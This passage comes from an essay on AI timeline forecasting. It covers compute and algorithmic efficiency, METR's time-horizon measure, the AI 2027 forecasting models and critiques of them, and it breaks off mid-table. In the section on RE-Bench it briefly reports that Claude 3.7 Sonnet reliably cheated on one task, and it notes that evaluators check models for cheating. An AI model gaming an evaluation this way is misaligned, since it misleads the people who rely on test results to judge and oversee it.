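Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the record as confirmation that pretraining still brings improvements. It is less clear whether the faster pace will last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw attributes the break to a backlog, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited all at once from two years of research and a store of unused computing power.

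If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. A fall from 0.99 in late 2022 to 0.76 by autumn 2026 averages about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the slow rate but well under half the fast one.

Some of the change could also be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that newer models do well on the test because developers train them on more code. Ivanov's results in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offer some reassurance about the code explanation. He measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and other material, and his main result about how loss relates to capability was much the same on all three.

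### Reasoning training and inference compute

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 despite the small change in loss, rising from 126 to 153 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning.

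Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress a loss measure misses. Among models with the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the pace of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He was unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models.

Adding the compute used for reinforcement learning to the total would fall far short of explaining the difference between GPT-4o and o3. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total would only double, which is about three months of growth when effective compute rises fifteenfold a year. Most of the gain must therefore appear in the efficiency term.

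The acceleration may also be partly a one-time gain. Compute for reinforcement learning can grow very quickly while it is a small share of a company's total, but later it can grow only as fast as the total. The blogger nostalgebraist applies a similar idea to Anthropic's recent acceleration in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each had one speedup, after which their models improved about twice as fast, but OpenAI's came in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore come from adopting large-scale reasoning training later, rather than from AI helping its researchers. The data for individual companies are sparse, but forecasters who attribute the whole acceleration to AI speeding up research risk projecting a feedback loop from a one-time gain.

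The size of the acceleration also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions.

Training totals also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent progress probably didn't come from letting models think for longer, an approach that would become too expensive to continue. A commenter on the post suggested checking whether the cost of running models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

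Models may also differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers proposed this hypothesis on 5 December 2026 to explain why OpenAI's loss record has a sharp break and two capability indexes do not.

### What this does to the compute requirement

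Suppose a milestone requires 10^32 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the physical compute needed would fall to about 4 × 10^30 FLOP by 2029. If it grew sixfold each year, the physical compute needed would fall to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The requirement in a forecast stated in effective compute would still be 10^32 FLOP, because effective compute is measured here relative to 2026 algorithms.

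The table shows how long it takes to gain six orders of magnitude of effective compute, which is the gap between a 10^26 FLOP run and this requirement.

| Annual growth of the largest training run | Efficiency rises 3-fold a year | Efficiency rises 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 2-fold | 7.7 years | 5.6 years |
| None | 12.6 years | 7.7 years |

The choice between the two efficiency estimates changes the date by one year if training runs grow fivefold a year, and by almost five years if they don't grow. The last row is probably too optimistic, because some efficiency gains depend on larger runs.

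Kaplan's point about outside estimates makes the efficiency term even harder to measure. Suppose outsiders estimate that the best model's training compute rose 25-fold in three years, when it actually rose fivefold. Suppose also that the measured improvement would have taken 2,500 times as much compute with the old methods. The outside estimate implies that efficiency rose 100-fold, or 4.6-fold a year, but it actually rose 500-fold, or 7.9-fold a year. Overestimating the compute behind recent models therefore makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was.

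The same correction can also move a forecast later or earlier, depending on the forecaster's method. A forecaster who multiplies the lower compute figure by an assumed efficiency trend will conclude that today's models are further from the requirement and move the date later. One who works backwards from measured capability will leave that distance unchanged, raise the estimated rate of efficiency gains, and move the date earlier. The second revision is better supported, because learning that a model took less compute to train doesn't make it less capable.

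### Limits on further growth

Physical compute can't grow fivefold a year for long. At that rate, training runs would go from 10^26 to 10^29 FLOP in a little over four years. The larger run would take 29 million H100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of full speed. The chips would cost about $870 billion and draw some 20 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Chips that did three times as much per dollar would still cost nearly $300 billion. A company could spread that cost over several years of use, but the necessary chip factories and power stations would also have to exist.

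Training smaller models reduces this pressure without removing it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a shortage of chips for experiments would also slow algorithmic progress.

Data could also become a limit. In the experiments by Patel and Han, better data accounted for most of the efficiency gain, and developers can improve a fixed stock of web text only so far. AI-generated text might extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it. They also suspect that careful selection matters less for leading models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. For those models, the main benefit of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible, which an estimate of compute saved doesn't capture. However, they cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated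 researchers could find by trial and error, so progress on data might speed up once AI does more of the research.

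## METR's time horizon and its use as a forecasting measure

Nobody has found a way to measure the compute requirement directly, so since 2025 forecasters have increasingly extrapolated METR's time horizon, which they can measure. The AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer.

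### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are short tasks that take a person less than a minute, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and the other seven are research problems rated at eight hours each.

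Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored every run. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

**chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))**

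Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. As in the benchmark formula of Ho and colleagues, σ is an S-shaped curve, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. With a typical β of 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 65% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 35% chance on two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in their data.

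The measure is useful only if success depends on task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers other kinds of work, excludes from its main analysis benchmarks where β, the strength of that dependence, was below 0.25 for most models. At β = 0.25, the 80% horizon would be nearly 50 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, though readers often take it for the length of time the AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. An AI that fails a task near its 50% horizon may keep failing when it tries again. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had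 mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and its revisions

The best model in the March 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among models from 2024 alone, the doubling time appeared to be about three months, but there were too few of them for a reliable extrapolation.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which had 228 tasks, including 31 lasting eight hours or more, up from 14.

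| Version | Period | Doubling time (confidence interval) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper | Since 2019 | 212 days (171 to 249) | 3.3-fold |
| Version 1.0, updated through 2025 | Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days mainly because METR changed the tasks. On the new suite, the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper by lowering its start and raising its end. METR considers the new suite better, but thinks its tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

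| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra in March 2026. METR first published an estimate of 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours according to Aigazine, then corrected a mistake in its statistical method. The other rows show the January estimates.

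METR's further update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

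Other researchers have also found exponential growth, though not always at this speed. *BRIDGE* (2026), which infers task length from how well models perform, gives a doubling time of about six months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on version 1.1, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. November's figure shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

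### Turning a horizon into a date

To make a forecast, someone chooses the horizon that would count as reaching the milestone, and extends the trend:

**wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ today's horizon)**

Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, counts a year as 2,000 hours. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, the dates are:

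| Threshold at 50% success | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | 8 months (July 2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| One year | 5.6 | 23 months (October 2028) | 40 months (March 2030) |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds another 2.3 doublings, which take 9 months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one. An error in the starting horizon also moves the date, but Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. If the tasks in the suite are unusually easy or hard for AI, all the horizons shift together and the slope stays about the same.

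The formula has no term for compute, so using it means assuming that training runs and algorithms will keep improving as they have. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow can convert the doublings into effective compute. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year because training compute grows fivefold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If horizons double every four months, each doubling takes 0.39 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and reaching the one-year threshold takes 2.2 orders of magnitude more than today's best models have. With a seven-month doubling time, it takes 3.9. The result is again a compute requirement, but it is based on the performance of existing models instead of a comparison with the brain.

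### Cotra's horizon and METR's

Kwa and colleagues list Cotra's "effective horizon length" as related earlier work, but it refers to the amount of experience needed for each training signal, so a longer one raises the compute requirement. METR measures its time horizon on trained models, and a longer one means that AI is closer to being transformative.

Models now complete many 40-hour tasks after training mostly on short examples, which again supports Cotra's short-horizon anchor. If a brain-sized model could learn such tasks only from 40-hour examples, training it would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, according to Cotra's formula. That is roughly 80,000 times the largest known training run as of mid-2026, measured in the same units.

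### How reliable are the human times?

The early estimates for leading models depended on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 samples fell in the range that mattered most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but at none lasting two to four. METR's 59-minute estimate for the model came from fitting a smooth curve to those uneven results. Version 1.1 has more long tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest and used estimates for the rest.

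The times also depend on who does the work. On a small set of software problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled newcomer two hours but might take someone who already knows the project 24 minutes or less.

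In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for such problems. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and accounting for these raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger workers had attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the times recorded for long tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and the true trend would be faster than METR's.

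METR (2026) found a possible error in the opposite direction. Its March analysis suggests that random errors in the human times might make the leading models' 50% horizons about 30% too high, although the reduction needed could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. A 30% reduction would delay a forecast by only two months if horizons double every four months.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. In METR's data, tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but beyond that difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but anyone who extends it to time horizons of a month or a year must assume that difficulty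 keeps rising at the same rate, and there is hardly any data on tasks that long.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or a need for real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But AI improved about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones.

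Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that horizons can also be much longer on some tasks than on METR's. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that, as of March 2026, public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. This is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. He had expected a ratio of four, and now thinks that a ratio well over 100 is plausible.

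Greenblatt's explanation is that an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. His system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects, though the code quality was low. The estimate rests on a few demonstrations, and he thinks the time horizon at 90% reliability is far shorter.

A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at a four-month doubling time, so the choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice between a one-month and a one-year horizon. Most AI research is unlike these tasks because its experiments are expensive or take judgement to interpret. Greenblatt therefore expects AI's ability to do such tasks to speed up research only moderately on its own. Still, the result is part of why he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end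 of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

Greenblatt thought horizons on a random selection of tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap. From data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work, Naam derived 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer.

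Some of this gap may come from the comparison. Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rather than using METR measurements of the same models. METR had also checked that people could complete the tasks in its original suite, whereas some tasks at a company may be impossible. If 10% are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.6, this cuts its 80% horizon by more than half. If over 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. But the difference between clean tasks and real work is genuine. According to Faisal, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite.

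In its November update, METR also tested models' judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

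METR accepts much of this criticism. In a January 2026 clarification (METR, 2026), one of the main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily job. It defends the growth trend more firmly than the horizon lengths themselves because it has found similar exponential growth in other domains.

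### Which threshold matters

Even if the trend holds exactly, a forecaster has to choose how long a horizon is long enough. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt used one-month tasks at 80% success as the point where automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. GPT-5's 80% horizon was then about half an hour. Reaching one month would take about eight and a half doublings, or about four years at the 170 days per doubling he expected.

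Greenblatt thought it would take about two more years after this threshold to automate research engineering, and another 3 to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. He also expected horizons to become less meaningful beyond one month. Kokotajlo cut his threshold for automated coding from a three-year horizon to a one-year horizon, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months if horizons double every four months.

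The answer also depends on whether growth stays exponential. Someone who can manage a project lasting several months can often manage one lasting years, because the same skills are enough. If AI becomes similarly good at noticing and correcting its mistakes, each doubling should be easier and take less time than the last, making growth superexponential. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the one-year threshold is 18 months away instead of 23.

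METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which is superexponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data are compatible with several shapes. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper, also doubts that fitting curves to the data can settle the question. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, he points out that changing the assumption about superexponential growth can move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers time horizon "too poorly defined" to determine the right value, and left it out of his own model. He expects more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up researchers, to give narrower ranges.

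### Can it still separate the newest models?

Adding longer tasks requires many hours of human work. The human attempts in the original study took 2,529 hours in total. Having four people each complete the same one-month task would take 668 hours, and a one-year task would take 8,000. Evaluating a new model usually takes at least one or two weeks, partly because reviewers have to check whether it cheated. METR has not measured every leading model, and it lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among those without an estimate.

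In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time horizon chart might soon be obsolete. Version 1.1 can no longer separate the best models. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

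The longer tasks from November raise that ceiling, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates. The new suite can probably distinguish GPT-6 Astra from the models of a year earlier, when the best horizon was about five hours. Two leading models released a few months apart may differ by only one doubling of the horizon, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the human times.

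## The two AI 2027 models: time-horizon extension and benchmarks-and-gaps

In April 2025, a month after METR published its time-horizon trend, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* with two models that used the trend. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder for internal use. It defines this as the point when the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The agents need not be good at deciding which experiments to run.

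The scenario's date did not come from these models. In AXRP's *50*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said the date was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when work on the scenario began in early 2024. The team added the models late in the project and used them mainly to explain its reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

### Extending the time horizon

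The simpler model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. It assumes the horizon doubles every 4.5 months (80% range: 2.5 to 9 months), a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and the 3.5 months it found for models released since 2024.

The forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic, then at Harvard University and an intern at METR, chose six weeks of work, with a range from 16 hours to two years. Lifland chose ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough if the tasks resembled real work and the best engineers had set the times. But METR's tasks come with clear feedback, and the people it timed were new to the code, so he raised the threshold twentyfold.

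They also assigned probabilities to three possible shapes for the curve. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. The table shows the waits at the median inputs, before any speedup from AI.

| Threshold | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
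|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. Reaching the higher one takes more than two years longer if growth is exponential, but only eight months longer if it is superexponential.

The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than the public can use.

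### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland trusted the benchmarks-and-gaps model much more. It estimates each difference between test tasks and real work separately, instead of raising the horizon threshold to cover them all.

The benchmarks-and-gaps model begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks, such as writing a script to train a model or making code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic left out two, one because a model could do well on it by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. On the remaining five, people had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, a score higher than about 95% of human attempts and roughly what they thought the best person would average.

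They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. For the simulation, though, each forecaster supplied a range of dates. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used September 2025 to January 2031.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench still has seven gaps to cross. The table gives median estimates for each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with Lifland's 80% ranges in brackets.

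| Gap | What the AI must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
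| Specialisation | The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Whatever the forecasters had not thought of | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The benchmarks-and-gaps model estimates the first gap with the same method as the simpler model. Lifland expected an AI that saturates RE-Bench to have an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. His median estimate for the horizon it needs next is about 90 hours, a little over half a working month, although the milestone describes one-month tasks. Five doublings of about three months each would take 15 months, but the wide ranges around his estimates raise the simulated median to 18.

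The other estimates depend more on judgement. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that losing the ability to keep the best of many attempts would set an AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because vague real-world work is even harder, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that can handle month-long projects will already have learned much of what it needs. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges. Jurkovic found in METR's data that AI had reached a given success rate on messy tasks 7 to 15 months later than on clean ones.

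FutureSearch was more optimistic than either Lifland or Jurkovic about the time horizon, but allowed much more time for everything that benchmarks leave out. It noted that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, but it expected AI to perform about as well as people in this respect by the time it reached the feedback gap. It still expected a long delay because it doubted that human-level planning without easily obtained feedback would arrive soon, and because AI would need to weigh the unclear and changing goals of many people. It gave no separate case for its 14.7 months of unknown difficulties, and the rationale that Lifland and Jurkovic published for that estimate repeats the one for feedback loops word for word.

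### How the simulation combines the gaps

For every gap except the time horizon, the simulation draws from a distribution that is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. For feedback loops, the range is 0.8 to 45, and the median is the square root of 0.8 × 45, which is 6.

The draws also have a correlation of 0.7, because if one gap takes a long time to close, the others probably will too. Without the correlation, long and short gaps would often cancel out. Lifland's gaps would add up to about six months if they were all at the bottom of their ranges, and nearly 25 years if they were all at the top.

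Both models then convert months of progress at the 2024 pace into calendar months. They assume that algorithms and compute each contributed half of AI progress in 2024:

**overall pace = ½ × pace of algorithmic progress + ½ × pace of compute growth**

In the simpler model, algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 times its 2024 pace because of the AI tools of 2025. Lifland expected algorithmic progress to reach 8.5 times its 2024 pace by the time a superhuman coder arrives, and Jurkovic expected 5.5 times. With Lifland's figure, overall progress at that point is 4.75 times as fast as in 2024.

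In the published code, the pace of algorithmic progress rises by a constant percentage with each month of progress. At Lifland's medians, the time-horizon-extension model requires about 60 months of progress, which take 31 calendar months. The 42.5 months of progress needed to close the gaps in the benchmarks-and-gaps model take about 22. AI assistance therefore roughly halves the wait for a superhuman coder.

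The simulations gave these medians, with 80% ranges:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | August 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

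All three personally forecast later dates than their models produced. Lifland did so because the framework might be poor or omit something, and because other approaches pointed to later dates.

### Where compute enters

Neither model contains a brain-based compute requirement or any figure in FLOP. Both use a month of progress at the 2024 pace in place of effective compute, since it combines growth in training runs with improvement in algorithms. If effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year, 60 months corresponds to a requirement roughly five orders of magnitude above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In an update of Davidson's model, Crox estimated a similar gap of 5.4 orders of magnitude from the best models of 2024, but for automating all AI research instead of coding alone.

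The forecasters assumed that the growth rate of compute would halve from 2029, because companies can't keep increasing their spending so quickly, and that the human contribution to progress would halve from about 2028, because research teams can't keep growing so quickly either. These assumptions mostly affect the late tail of the forecasts, since about half of Lifland's simulated futures reach a superhuman coder before the slowdowns matter much. When he revised the compute projections in May 2025, the median moved by two months in the benchmarks-and-gaps model and didn't change in the time-horizon-extension model.

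### The same work moved two forecasters in opposite directions

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, by which it means top-expert-dominating AI.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |

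Lifland started with late dates partly because he thought people who already expect AI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. He moved to 2050 after underestimating progress on two benchmarks. He later moved from 2035 to 2032 because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates, and RE-Bench scores were higher, than he had expected. The finished models led him to move to 2031.

Kokotajlo moved the other way in February 2025, and gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as his main reason. Lifland said on AXRP that Kokotajlo had believed AI mostly lacked the ability to keep working through long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of suitable training might supply it. Kokotajlo also knew of hardly any benchmark that would remain unsaturated after 2027. The gaps model addresses that second point. Lifland estimated that two years of progress would remain even after an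 AI could do month-long projects with clear instructions and tests. Kokotajlo added that he probably found the argument convincing because events such as an apparent slowdown in pretraining had already changed his intuitions.

The gap between the two medians narrowed from eight years in mid-2024 to three by April 2025. Their convergence is weak evidence that either median is right, because both men were responding to the same model, which Lifland had helped build.

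### titotal's objection to the curve

In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal published a long critique of the models, focused mainly on the time-horizon extension. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several errors but defends the approach.

The most important objection concerned the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction *d* of the time the last one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period:

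**time until the horizon is infinite = first doubling time ÷ (1 − d)**

With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a *d* of 0.9, that period is 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. If AI in 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the superexponential curve would reach Lifland's ten-year threshold only eight months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than 13 years.

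The project replied that it is wrong to change only the starting horizon, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. An AI with a much shorter horizon would therefore be at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. If the curve is extended back from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes 16 years and the total delay is about 160 years.

That answers the nanosecond example but leaves the date almost entirely dependent on two inputs, the first doubling time and *d*. Lifland told AXRP that he had set *d* to 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable, and the April model gave it no range. Small changes matter a great deal:

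| Each doubling shorter by | Ten-year horizon after | Infinite horizon after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months | Never |
| 5% | 51 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

The AI Futures Project defends superexponential growth in time horizons with a theoretical argument. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length never drops below an 80% success rate, however long the task, so its horizon is infinite. If such an AI needs only a finite amount of effective compute, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The project now thinks it should have given this kind of growth a probability of more than 45%.

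The argument is sound if success rates stay high at every length, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland expects it to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, while the April model started it at 15 minutes. He later estimated how much easier longer doublings should be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates gave a *d* of about 0.93 between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 0.7 between weeks and years. These estimates imply that the curve was too steep at short horizons and not steep enough at long ones.

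### The RE-Bench fit, the graph and the speedup

titotal also objected that the RE-Bench curve rested on a guessed ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed that scores would level off at about 2.0, give or take 0.25, and reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the saturation date by about half a year. But a curve with a ceiling below 1.5 would never reach saturation, so the assumption guaranteed that the benchmark would fall. METR's own estimates of the highest possible scores averaged 1.67 across the seven tasks. The project defended using judgement to set the ceiling, since there is no reason to think AI will stop improving just above its current score.

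A related complaint was that readers could easily mistake the fitted curve for an input to the simulation. The project replied that the write-up listed the forecasters' separate ranges, but it added a clarification. It also agreed that it had joined the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts of the model badly.

Neither model produced the best-known graph from *AI 2027*. Its curve was supposed to make each doubling of the time horizon 15% easier, while the models used 10%. Well after the critique, the project found that the graph's code was also wrong, because it applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon. The resulting curve was at the aggressive edge of the model's simulations for 2025.

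Members of the project had nevertheless cited new AI systems that landed near this curve as evidence for the forecast. They apologised for the graph but argued that it had understated their case, because the model's typical path was lower in 2025 and the same results would have been further ahead of it. This is a fair point about the speed of progress, but as the project acknowledges, those results provided little evidence about the disputed claim that growth was superexponential.

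titotal's most consequential discovery was an error in the speedup. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *extra* speed that AI provides, but the code interpolated the total.

| Progress towards a superhuman coder | Published code | Intended calculation |
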